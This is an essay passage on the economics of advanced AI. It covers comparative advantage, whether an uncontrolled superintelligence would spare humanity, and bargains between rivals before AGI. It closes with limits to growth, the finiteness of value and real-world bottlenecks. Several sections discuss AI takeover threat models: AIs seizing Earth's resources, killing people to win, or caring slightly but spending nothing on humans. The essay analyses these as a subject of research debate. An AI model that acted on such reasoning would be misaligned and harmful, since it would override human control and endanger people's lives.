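In the example, *v* is 5 tools and *e* × *p* is 1,000, if the extra machines cost nothing. For a party strong enough to use force, taking the power pays when

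*e* × *p* > *g* + *c*

where *g* is what that party gains by trading with the person and *c* is what it costs to take the power, both per hour.

If property rights were secure, someone who owned 20 kilowatts could live on ten and rent out the other ten for up to 1,000 tools an hour, two hundred times what they could make by working. People would then live on rent and would not need a comparative advantage in anything.

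A shortage of machines would also help. If each extra machine takes *h* tools an hour to build and maintain, a kilowatt earns only 100 − *h*. The person can pay for their own support once *h* reaches 99.5, when hardware uses up 99.5 percent of what a machine produces.

### Noah Smith's case for well-paid work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) bases his optimism on the limited supply of computing power at any given time. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but AI needs computing power and human brains don't. Similarly, an employer who types faster than anyone else still hires a typist, because the employer's time is worth more on other work.

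Smith imagines a unit of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the AI as the engineer and the human as the doctor yields $2,200. If the AI saw the patient instead, the total would be $1,000 plus whatever the human could produce at something else, which Smith assumes is less than $200. So the human gets the doctor's job, despite producing a fifth as much value in it as the AI would.

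Many technologists object that computing will become too cheap for its scarcity to matter. Smith replies that more AI makes society richer and that a richer society demands more of what AI does best, so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising. This argument holds only if demand keeps pace with the supply of machines. A person who makes tools at a twentieth of a machine's speed can't charge more per hour than a twentieth of the price of an hour of machine time. If factories could make machines cheaply and without limit, the most that person could charge would fall, however rich society became.

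Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how much people earn. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that people could keep an advantage in a handful of leftover tasks and earn a fraction of what they earn now. Smith himself mentions a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages drop suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task.

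Smith acknowledges that energy is the weak point in his argument. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed city land for stables and people's time to look after them, and both became more valuable in other uses once motor vehicles arrived. People and AI both need energy, so if more energy were all it took to make more computing power, Smith writes, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI.

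He gives two reasons to doubt that it will come to this. First, chips are limited by much more than energy. Under Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices, by contrast, have changed little. Second, he expects that before people go hungry, governments will tax AI's owners or restrict AI's energy use. When he republished the essay two years later, he stressed that he had called well-paid work possible, not certain, and that it might depend on legal limits on the land and energy that data centres use.

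Rock's law describes how chips have been made so far, so it is weak evidence about what chips would cost once AI systems designed the factories and robots built them. Smith's argument would matter most at that point.

### Why Arnault keeps his $77

Yudkowsky's essay is about uncontrolled superintelligences, machines far more capable than people. He compares the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to the same fraction of the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault has $170 billion, so that fraction is about $77. He can afford to give that away, but his wealth gives him no reason to, and he does not give $77 to everyone who would like it.

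You also couldn't count on selling him a biscuit for $77, even if he would get $77 worth of enjoyment from it, because he can buy biscuits for less elsewhere. Similarly, people who wanted to buy sunlight from a superintelligence would have to offer something it couldn't make using less sunlight than they asked for.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic of comparative advantage. In his example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. By specialising and trading, one cuts its labour from 26 hours to 25 and the other from 50 to 45, even though the first is faster at making both. He objects that the theory assumes both countries will go on existing. Europeans who reached the Americas, for example, sometimes found it more profitable to take the inhabitants' land than to trade with them.

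He and Smith therefore agree about what happens when energy can freely become computing power, but they disagree about who is in charge. Smith assumes that people own the AI and that their governments can restrain it, and he lists AI demanding ownership of its own means of production as a separate worry. Yudkowsky assumes that no government that can restrain it remains. Smith's argument is a useful guide to what people should protect as long as they hold that authority, but it gives no reason to expect that they will keep it.

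### How little concern would be enough

If trade isn't enough to protect people, they might still survive because an AI cared about them slightly. Soares argues that a wholly indifferent AI would not spare them, because it would want to use Earth's resources and to remove people before they built a rival superintelligence.

Christiano answers that if only a billionth or less of the available resources is at stake, almost any preference about people would outweigh those resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion under Soares's post, adds that managing the danger of a rival would take few resources, because several superintelligent guards for every person would not use much compared with what it takes to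 feed people.

It is hard to know whether an AI would have even this much concern. Christiano points out that humans, the one intelligent species we can observe, would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. An AI with a mix of preferences has many chances to end up with a little kindness among them, and developers train AI systems to imitate and please people. He concedes that long training in situations where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

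Soares grants that an AI that used a trillionth of its resources on people in exactly the right way might well give them an enjoyable future. But he thinks most ways of caring about weaker creatures would go wrong. An AI might grant people's wishes and leave only the most careful of them alive. Or it might find a similar use of the same resources that it prefers. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures capable of friendship.

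This is a fair warning about what survival might be like. It is less convincing as a reason to expect extinction, because an AI that improved people beyond recognition would still have to care about them in some way. Soares would probably count that outcome as death, and the dispute is partly about what "death" means.

A reply to the Redwood Research post makes the sharper objection that an agent can care slightly about something and still spend nothing on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI with linear goals could care slightly about people and spend nothing on them.

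Numbers from the same discussion illustrate how this could happen. One commenter on the Redwood Research post imagined an AI that values a star as much as a thousand human lives, so it would give up at most 8 million stars to save 8 billion people. If it could reach a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a billionth of its resources would be one galaxy, and it would let everyone die rather than give that up. Even a trillionth would be 100 million stars, more than ten times the most it would give up.

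So a larger universe helps people only if the AI is willing to give up more for them when it has more. An AI that sets aside a fixed fraction of its resources for people, as a charitable person might, can spare Earth more easily the more it has. If it would give up only a fixed number of stars for them, a larger universe makes people no safer, and the AI loses more resources through any delay in reaching that universe.

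Redwood Research's author replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to pay a billionth to a trillionth of one's resources, and that he finds such concern fairly natural. Concern of that size is enough by definition, so the remaining question is how likely AIs are to have it. The post's guess is about 85%, assuming that AIs have already taken over. It also gives a roughly 20% chance that slight concern would fail anyway, because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another to expand, or never got round to acting on such a small priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that slight concern exists and is enough.

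Even the optimists in this debate think an AI takeover could kill billions of people. The post estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, partly because killing them might help the AIs win. Christiano thinks a takeover would be about as likely as not to kill billions, most probably in a conflict between AI systems. In a war between equally powerful AIs, a few days' lead can decide who gets most of the resources, so sparing people could mean giving up far more than a billionth of those resources.

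### Dividing instead of gambling

Two parties that want different amounts can sometimes both do better by agreeing on a division than by fighting for everything. Suppose the total is a billion *k*, where *k* is the scale of the satiable party's goal. The other party's goal is linear, and it counts owning everything as 1. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking the lot. Alternatively, they could agree to give the satiable party a millionth of the total, or 1,000*k*:

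| | Satiable party | Linear party |
|---|---|---|
| Fight at even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Divide | almost exactly 1 | 0.999999 |

Both parties nearly double what they can expect. The satiable party gives up a 50% chance of owning a vast surplus it had almost no use for, and in return it no longer risks getting nothing.

More generally, suppose the satiable party would win a fight with probability *q*. Ignoring the costs of fighting, it prefers any share larger than −*k* ln(1 − *q*) to a fight, and the linear party prefers giving up any share smaller than *q* times the total. At even odds, every share between 0.69*k* and 500 million *k* benefits both. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, the satiable party could ask for almost 1,000*k* and get everything it needs. If it has no chance of winning, the linear party gains nothing by giving it a share.

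That makes timing important. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, by the research organisation Forethought, looks at agreements that rivals might make before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It compares these agreements with insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Similarly, once rivals know who has won a contest, the winner has nothing left to insure against. The usual advice is to put off such decisions until people understand more, but waiting could mean losing the chance to make a deal.

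Two parties that value resources linearly have less to gain from dividing them. At even odds, a fight gives each an expected half, and so does an equal split. But if a war would destroy a tenth of the total, each could expect only 45% from fighting, and both would prefer any split that gave each more than that. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites the political scientist James Fearon for the point that two fully informed states should always prefer a settlement that roughly matches their odds of winning over a war.

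Linear parties can also gain if they want some of the same things. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* imagines people who each value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that everyone values. Suppose there are a million of them, with one unit of resources each. Acting alone, each would buy simulations worth 1,000 to them. If they all spend their unit on the shared good instead, each gets a million units worth 1 apiece, for a total of 1,000,000, which is a thousand times better. This fits Ord's description, in *Moral Trade*, of an exchange that leaves each side believing the world is a better place.

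Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) build on such exchanges in *Convergence and Compromise*. They doubt that everyone will come to agree about what is good, and they think a very good future is more likely if some people work out what would be best and bargain with the rest to get it. If those people want something that others value little, they may be able to get a lot of it by giving up little in return.

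All of this requires agreements that bind the winner. In the first example, a linear party that won would gain a millionth by breaking its promise. A slight attachment to keeping promises might outweigh that gain, but an agent with no such attachment would need some outside force to hold it to the deal. The satiable party can't enforce the deal if it has just lost all its power.

Threats could undo the gains even where agreements hold. One party may commit to producing something another party hates unless that party gives it more resources. Satiable parties would be easy targets. One that held 500 million *k* could hand over all but 5*k* and lose less than 1% of its satisfaction, so it would give up almost everything it owned to avoid a larger loss of satisfaction. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such extortion could cancel the benefits of trade or leave the world worse off than it would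 have been without trade.

In March 2026, a commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* wrote that they would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together, aimed at values both accept, rather than race to build one and guarantee each other some influence afterwards. Such a guarantee could benefit both countries, since neither knows which would win the race. But two rival powers spreading into space might fight, threaten each other, or use up shared resources in the rush to claim them. If they built one superintelligence together, they would have to trust it, but neither would have to rely on the other to keep its word in distant galaxies.

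## Two views on whether growth can continue forever

People find it easier to share a total that keeps growing, since each can have more without taking it from the others. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries. Some writers see no reason for growth to end, because people keep learning to get more from the same matter and energy. Others calculate that if growth continued at close to its present rate, within ten thousand years every atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy as large as today's world economy.

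The disagreement is partly about what kind of growth is meant to last. An economy of size 100 that gains 2 every year never stops growing, but its growth rate falls from 2% at the start to about 0.1% after a thousand years. An economy that gains 2% every year doubles about every 35 years. The physical arguments are mainly against steady percentage growth, while arguments for endless progress often require only the slower kind.

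### Why knowledge might have no ceiling

The economist Julian Simon, in *The Ultimate Resource II* (1996), argued that human ingenuity creates resources faster than people use them up. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2011) reproduces, he wrote that natural resources "are not finite in any meaningful economic sense". Nobody knows how much copper there is, for example, and people keep finding new deposits, learning to work poorer ores, recycling what they have and using less of it for each job. People want copper for what it does, such as carrying messages, and sending a message takes far less copper than it did a century earlier. Simon did not mean that Earth contains an infinite mass of copper.

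Simon also did not treat Earth's boundary as the limit. According to Econlib, he compared resources to a line, which is finite if two points mark its ends. Putting an end point at Earth's surface would leave out everything in space. The comparison shows that nobody knows the size of the stock, but an unknown quantity can still be finite. His argument works better for copper than for energy, because people can recycle copper but not usable energy. Simon nevertheless claimed in a chapter title that even the supply of energy can be infinite.

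The growth theory of Paul Romer, who stressed that designs are not rival, explains how an economy could grow without more materials. In a stripped-down version, output is

*Y* = *A* × *X*

where *X* stands for rival inputs such as land, machines and energy, and *A* measures how good the available designs are. Better designs raise output even if *X* never changes.

In Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), researchers add to the stock of designs each year by

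Δ*A* = *δ* × *H* × *A*

where *H* is the amount of skilled labour in research and *δ* is its productivity. Designs then improve by a constant percentage, *δH*, every year. A fixed number of researchers can therefore keep growth going forever.

That result depends on the last *A* in the formula, which means that researchers with twice as many designs to build on invent twice as many new ones. If the yearly gain rose only with the square root of *A*, the stock of designs would grow roughly as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero. Romer's model shows that fixed inputs alone need not stop growth, but it cannot show that good ideas never become scarce, because it assumes this.

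The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which Nat Eliason excerpts in his reading notes, that people's ability to transform nature "is limited only by the laws of physics". In his view, people with the right knowledge can achieve anything those laws permit, so although problems never end, none of them is an impassable barrier.

In the text of an Oxford talk, Deutsch (2005) says that the open-ended creation of knowledge requires matter, energy and evidence. It takes matter and energy to build computers and record results, and evidence to choose between competing explanations. The evidence people used to test Newton's law of gravity, he notes, had been falling on every square metre of Earth for billions of years before anyone used it. Evidence of that kind is plentiful, and many people can use it at once, whereas matter and energy that one person is using are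 unavailable to others. Even if his argument is right, growth could still become very slow, because solving problems forever doesn't require each solution to add 2% to output.

### What 2% a year adds up to

The economist Robin Hanson expects people eventually to learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms. After that they could grow only by getting more atoms, and the speed of light limits how fast they can do so. In *Limits to growth*, Hanson (2009) asked what would happen if the world economy kept doubling every 15 years for ten thousand years, which is 667 doublings, or growth by a factor of 10^200. In the passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), he estimates that there are about 10^70 atoms in the galaxy and about ten billion people. After three thousand years of such growth, each atom would have to support the equivalent of one person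 at today's standard of living, and after ten thousand years, the equivalent of 10^140 people.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, repeated the exercise with a growth rate of 2%, which is nearer to that of the richest countries. Over 8,200 years,

1.02^8,200 = 10^(8,200 × 0.0086) ≈ 3 × 10^70

For the number of atoms, he took a high estimate of the galaxy's mass, 4.5 trillion Suns, and divided it by the mass of a hydrogen atom:

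(4.5 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^30 kg) / (1.67 × 10^−27 kg) ≈ 5 × 10^69

So each atom would have to support about six of today's world economies.

The count of atoms is too high, since most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter and not atoms at all. But correcting it would barely change the date. At 2% a year an economy grows a thousandfold every 350 years, so even if the count were a thousand times too high, the limit would arrive only 350 years sooner. The growth rate matters much more:

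| Annual growth | Years until there is one present world economy per atom |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 32,000 |
| 1% | 16,000 |
| 2% | 8,100 |
| 4.7% (doubling every 15 years) | 3,500 |
| 30% | 610 |

Light from Earth takes about 60,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy, so in all these cases many of the atoms would still be out of reach.

One reply is that the number of atoms doesn't limit economic value. A painting can sell for $100 million although its paint weighs very little, and a better painting needn't weigh more. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that value could in principle grow this way. Someone might discover an experience that people value at $10^85, or 10^71 times the world's current annual output, and a single person made of 10^28 atoms could have it.

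He then asks what valuing anything that highly would involve. Suppose a person values their own life at about a year of world output and cares only about average results. They would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of the experience. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took this gamble, they would probably all die.

Karnofsky also imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would produce that much value in about 9,000 years. (He says 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, which adds little more than a century at this growth rate.) If growth continued for another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year 20 billion times better still.

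He says his argument is not a proof, but that nobody has given a good reason to expect 2% growth to last so long when the trend is only a couple of centuries old. If people did learn how to arrange matter to get the most of what they value, he would expect them to approach the limit quickly, rather than by growing 2% a year for thousands of years.

Growth could therefore be very fast before it reaches a ceiling. Judging by earlier changes in the growth rate, Hanson expected the economy to start doubling every week or two within about seventy years. At one doubling every 15 days, the economy would grow by a factor of 10^70 in less than ten years. But Center on Long-Term Risk raises the possibility that the fastest growth is already over. The world economy grew by close to 6% a year in the mid-1960s and by about 3.5% in 2012.

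### A galaxy full of workers

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, tried to work out how much growth the galaxy could support over the next 100,000 years. They start with what people could invest now. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and if one discounts all future output at 2%, that stream is worth $5 quadrillion today. (The paper has $50 quadrillion, apparently a slip, but it doesn't affect the result below.)

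Next they turn the whole galaxy, 3 × 10^42 kilograms of it, into people weighing 70 kilograms each. That makes about 4 × 10^40 people. They need no food, air or ground to stand on, and each produces $1 million a year from the first day. Over 100,000 years they produce $4 × 10^51. The annual growth rate that would turn the first sum into the second is

(4 × 10^51 / 5 × 10^15)^(1/100,000) − 1 ≈ 0.08%

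More extravagant assumptions raise the rate surprisingly little:

| What the galaxy becomes | Implied annual growth |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, at about $5 a milligram | 0.075% |
| People who each produce $1 million a year | 0.08% |
| People who each produce today's entire world output | 0.1% |
| People who each produce $10^100 a year | 0.3% |

These rates are averages, so an economy could grow faster for a while. At 2% a year, it would reach the total growth possible in the 0.08% case in about 4,200 years and then have to stop growing.

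One reason to discount future benefits, or count them for less than present ones, is that money invested today will have grown by the time the benefits arrive. Sandberg and Manheim argue that this reason weakens for the very distant future if investments can't keep growing at 2%, though they note that few policies concern a future that distant.

The dollar figures are only illustrations, since nothing in physics says what a person can produce. Sandberg and Manheim's argument about space is on firmer ground. A civilisation that expands in all directions at the speed of light, *c*, through matter of density *ρ* can have reached at most

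(4π/3) × *c*³ × *ρ* × *t*³

of mass after time *t*. The percentage growth rate of anything proportional to *t*³ is 3/*t*. After 100 years, the civilisation's supply of matter would be growing by 3% a year, after 1,000 years by 0.3%, and after 10,000 years by 0.03%.

They conclude that economic growth must eventually slow from exponential to polynomial, meaning that the economy can grow no faster than some fixed power of time. That follows only if the value people can get from each kilogram of matter is limited. If value per kilogram kept rising by 2% a year, total value would rise by at least 2% a year, however slowly the supply of matter grew.

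### Getting more from each joule

So far, the world economy has been getting more output from each unit of energy, but not enough to stop its energy use from rising, and its use of materials is rising too. In 2025 it grew by roughly 3%, while the Energy Institute reported a 1.7% rise in energy supply, so output per joule rose by a little over 1%. Some rich countries, including Britain, have cut their energy use while their economies grew, partly by importing goods that other countries used energy to make.

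If energy use kept growing by 1.7% a year, in about 540 years it would equal all the sunlight that strikes Earth, and in about 1,800 years it would equal the Sun's whole output. Waste heat would make Earth uninhabitable well before then. If energy use stopped growing, sustaining 2% annual economic growth for a thousand years would require output per joule to rise 400-million-fold. Some current improvements can't go nearly that far. Typical solar panels can improve less than fivefold before they reach their physical limit, and the best desalination membranes can improve even less.

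Other improvements have no such obvious limit. A film can get better without using more electricity. The textbook chapter *Economic Growth Limits* argues that the economy still could not grow at any significant rate once physical growth had stopped. One argument for this view is about prices. After 500 years of 2% growth, the economy would be 20,000 times larger. If people still spent the same amount on energy as today, somebody with a tiny share of the world's income could buy the entire supply. Since everyone needs energy, its owners would raise the price long before that. This is a good reason to think energy will never become a negligible expense, but it doesn't show that growth would stop, because in the simple version of Romer's model better designs raise output whatever the fixed inputs cost.

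More years of data won't settle the matter soon. If output per joule followed the S-shaped curve that biologists use for populations, and could rise to at most a million times its present level, its growth rate today would be only about one part in a million lower than with no ceiling. That difference is too small to detect. The slowdown would become noticeable only as output per joule neared the ceiling, and by then it might be many centuries too late to plan for it.

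### From finite states to finite value

Sandberg and Manheim make a separate, broader argument that would limit every kind of value, not only what people buy and sell. As far as physicists know, a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited number of bits. Sandberg and Manheim put the limit for the Milky Way at about 2.5 × 10^106 bits. Since *n* bits have 2^*n* possible states, the galaxy has a finite number of distinguishable states, though that number is far too long to write out.

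They then define one state of the world as having more value than another if someone would choose it over the other. These choices rank the states, and in a finite ranking the best state can be only a finite number of steps above the worst.

A place in a list isn't an amount, however, and anyone who has to weigh up risks needs amounts. Could one of them be infinite? People do say that a human life is worth infinitely more than any quantity of fruit. But suppose the world has room for at most ten bananas. If a banana scores 1 and a life scores 11, a single life always outweighs all the bananas there could ever be, and nobody needs an infinite number to say so. With three goods, each worth more than any amount of the next, and at most *M* of each, scores of 1, *M* + 1 and (*M* + 1)² do the job. (The paper gives the last score as *M*² + 1, which is too low. If *M* is 10, ten of the middle good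 would score 110 and one of the best only 101.)

One commenter on Manheim's post *The Upper Limit of Value* pointed out that this works only for someone who knows the bound, *M*. A person who valued a life at 1,001 bananas, believing there could never be more than 1,000, might die for a million. Manheim agreed that anyone who literally holds such preferences would have to find the bound.

Gambles cause more trouble. If saving a life scores 11, a 1% chance of saving one scores 0.11, less than a banana. Someone who would give up any number of bananas for any chance of saving a life, however small, must give a life a higher score, and if chances can be as small as you like, no finite score is high enough. Sandberg and Manheim reply that some probabilities are too small to use. They imagine Robert, who gives up a guaranteed dollar for a 1 in 10^100 chance of $100 billion. Even if he won, it would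 seem far more likely to him that his bank statement was forged or his friends were mistaken. No evidence could convince him that he had won, and Sandberg and Manheim find it absurd to pay for something one could never believe had happened.

I would be less quick to call this absurd if Robert's prize were his daughter's happiness after his death. He could never confirm that either, but people often care about things they will never find out.

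Ord had raised a different objection in 2009, in a comment under Hanson's post. If there are finitely many states and each has a finite value, one of those values must be the highest, but that doesn't determine how high it is or how fast it rises with the volume of space. Three states could be worth 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 10^1,000. Ord added that the finite number of states was itself a conjecture, though probably true, and that some arrangements of matter might have infinite value.

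Sandberg and Manheim answer the last point with the scoring method, since a finite score can lead to all the same choices. As for how high the ceiling is, they argue that whoever assigns a value has to represent it in something physical, such as a brain or a computer. Using a looser limit on storage, they calculate that the largest whole number the galaxy could store has about 3 × 10^133 digits. More compact notations can express larger numbers, but only by skipping some numbers in between, so they can't distinguish every pair of states that differ slightly.

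That gives a numerical limit, but growth of 2% a year would take more than 10^135 years to reach it. Ord's objection about growth therefore stands. The argument from finite states supports the view that value is finite, but doesn't suggest that growth will slow in the next ten thousand years, or even the next ten trillion.

Percentages are also awkward to apply to value in this broad sense. As Sandberg and Manheim note, doubling every score or adding 17 to each leaves all of a person's choices the same. But adding 17 turns a rise from 1 to 2 (100% growth) into a rise from 18 to 19 (about 6%). Saying that value is growing by 2% a year means nothing until someone decides what counts as zero.

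### If the physics is wrong

Infinite value breaks ordinary moral reasoning, which is why Sandberg and Manheim wanted to show that value is finite. Bostrom explains in *Infinite Ethics* that if the universe contains infinitely many happy and infinitely many unhappy people, nothing anyone does changes either total. Some theories then imply that it makes no difference whether we cause or prevent another holocaust. Sandberg and Manheim answer that only the difference an act makes should count. Since nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of space is accelerating, an act can affect only a finite region.

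This answer relies on current physics, which could be mistaken. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true laws allow infinite value. A thousandth of infinity is still infinite, so the expected value of the future is infinite. Sandberg and Manheim concede this in their conclusion and compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

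There are good reasons to think the chance that growth can continue forever is small. New theories in physics have tended to add limits, as relativity did when it ruled out speeds that Newton's laws allow. Several separate findings would also have to be wrong before anyone could go on gathering resources forever. Even Freeman Dyson's scheme for endless thought on a finite store of energy fails if the expansion of space keeps accelerating. However, the objection still holds, because it requires only a small chance that growth can continue.

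Their better reply is about gambles that happen only once. Weighing outcomes by their probability makes sense for someone who will face many similar bets, because the wins and losses average out. But nobody can bet repeatedly on what the laws of physics are, or hedge against being wrong. So a reasonable person might decline to let a remote chance of infinity settle every decision. That person would need some other rule for one-off risks, and Sandberg and Manheim mention alternatives without choosing one.

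A commenter on Manheim's post suggested a way to have an infinite effect. According to a theory by the physicist Lee Smolin, new universes can arise from our own. Manheim replied that people could influence how many such universes there were, by making more black holes, but not what they contained. The commenter answered that the number was what mattered, because each new universe would produce an endless tree of others. If Smolin's theory is true, the commenter seems to be right.

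A small chance of new physics matters much less for predicting growth. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that resources are infinite should still plan for growth in the supply of resources to end.

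## The view that bottlenecks stop an intelligence long before physics does

Growth of 2% a year could continue for about eight thousand years before the number of atoms in the galaxy limited it. Many economists and engineers expect more ordinary limits to hold back a very capable AI first. Crops take months to ripen, concrete takes weeks to harden, and patients may have to take a drug for years before anyone knows whether it works. An intelligence that thought a million times faster than people would spend nearly all its time waiting for processes like these.

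### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. Suppose a fraction *w* of a job's original time can't be shortened, and the rest becomes *s* times faster. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

The same rule applies to research. Suppose a laboratory spends 100 days on each new version of a battery, 90 on design and analysis and 10 on a test. If its researchers think ten times faster, the cycle takes 19 days, a 5.3-fold improvement. If they think a hundred times faster, it takes 10.9 days. Even if they thought infinitely fast, the test would still take 10 days, so the laboratory could never work more than ten times as fast as before. If the test had taken up half the original cycle, the laboratory could at most double its speed.

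The law assumes a fixed list of steps, but a better thinker might change the list. If good simulations let the laboratory skip every second test, the limit rises from tenfold to twentyfold. The laboratory could also learn more in the same ten days by testing a thousand batteries side by side. Some waits are harder to avoid. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years has to last five years, unless doctors accept some earlier sign as a substitute.

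### When the scarcest input sets output

Economists use a more general version of this idea, in which one kind of work can partly make up for another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a set of tasks that are all necessary. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, no substitution is possible, and the scarcest task alone sets output. When σ is 1 or above, an unlimited amount of one task would make output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3.

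Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law for infinitely fast thought, with shares of spending in place of shares of time. Automating 90% of the economy would then raise output tenfold, compared with only 2.7-fold when σ is 0.3.

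| Work that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | × 1.01 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (a third) | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

So infinite productivity in a third of the economy might raise output by less than a fifth. But in this calculation the workers replaced by machines stay idle, and output would rise further if they moved to the remaining tasks. The bottom row shows that the result depends heavily on σ once machines do nearly everything.

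Jones and Tonetti find support for their model in American history. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, productivity growth in private businesses through 2023 would have been 87% lower. When machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the tasks that people still do soon limit the gains. The data are the weak point, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how quickly machines took over tasks, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improved falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and automation explains little of the growth.

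They also project the model forward, letting automation and research speed each other up. If machines keep improving at their past pace across business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. The model gives this result because nothing in it slows growth once machines do everything, whereas a real economy would run out of energy and matter first. But if people must always do even 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks.

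Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's critique, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than even the fast case allows. Economic data can't yet settle this. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of explosive growth and in mid-2026 showed no decisive evidence. But in Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, a future in which machines eventually do everything looks the same for the next 75 years as one in which they never do.

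Weak links don't necessarily make powerful AI safer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damaging a single link can cause serious harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software could hack the financial system long before it could do enough other work to make everyone rich.

### Work that happens outside the computer

Applying any of this to a particular technology requires estimating how long its slow steps take. The research institute Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), argues that almost nobody does this. It quotes a prediction by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that, after a year or two of radically faster invention, a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably have molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it could do AI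 research, but questions whether a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to building such spacecraft.

It proposes defining one technology precisely, fixing some assumptions about the AI (how many copies there are, how fast they run, what equipment they control) and estimating how long they would need. This kind of reasoning has worked before. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get one there but gunpowder could not. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples to make the point.

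Modeling a mind far better than our own may be impossible, so Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AIs that merely match the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, a smarter AI might still find a route they missed, but the result would at least show which extra abilities it needed. The essay therefore calls for measuring bottlenecks and doesn't claim that they set the limit.

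The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and a later guide to it, they distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, and the process in which people learn to use those products and institutions adapt, each with its own speed limit. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are widely known. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites self-driving cars, which took decades, as an example of AI having to learn by doing. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the pair expect transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades.

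People who hold this view don't think an AI that redesigned itself could escape these limits, because the limits lie outside it. They also think it shouldn't, so their argument is partly a recommendation that people keep such limits in place. The argument is strongest where people decide what to adopt and when. An AI that built its own factories wouldn't have to wait for customers or regulators, but it would still have to wait for concrete to harden and find out why its prototypes broke.

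### How far ahead anyone can see

An agent could skip many slow experiments if it could predict their results. In a chaotic system, however, small errors in what the agent knows at the start grow exponentially. If an error grows by a factor of e^(λ*t*) over a time *t*, a forecast stays useful for roughly

*T* = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose that in a simplified atmosphere errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A forecaster knows today's temperature to within 0.1 °C and will accept an error of 3.2 °C. That is 32 times larger, or five doublings, so the forecast is good for ten days. Better instruments help surprisingly little:

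| Initial error | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 10 days |
| 0.01 °C | 17 days |
| 0.001 °C | 23 days |
| 0.0000001 °C | 50 days |

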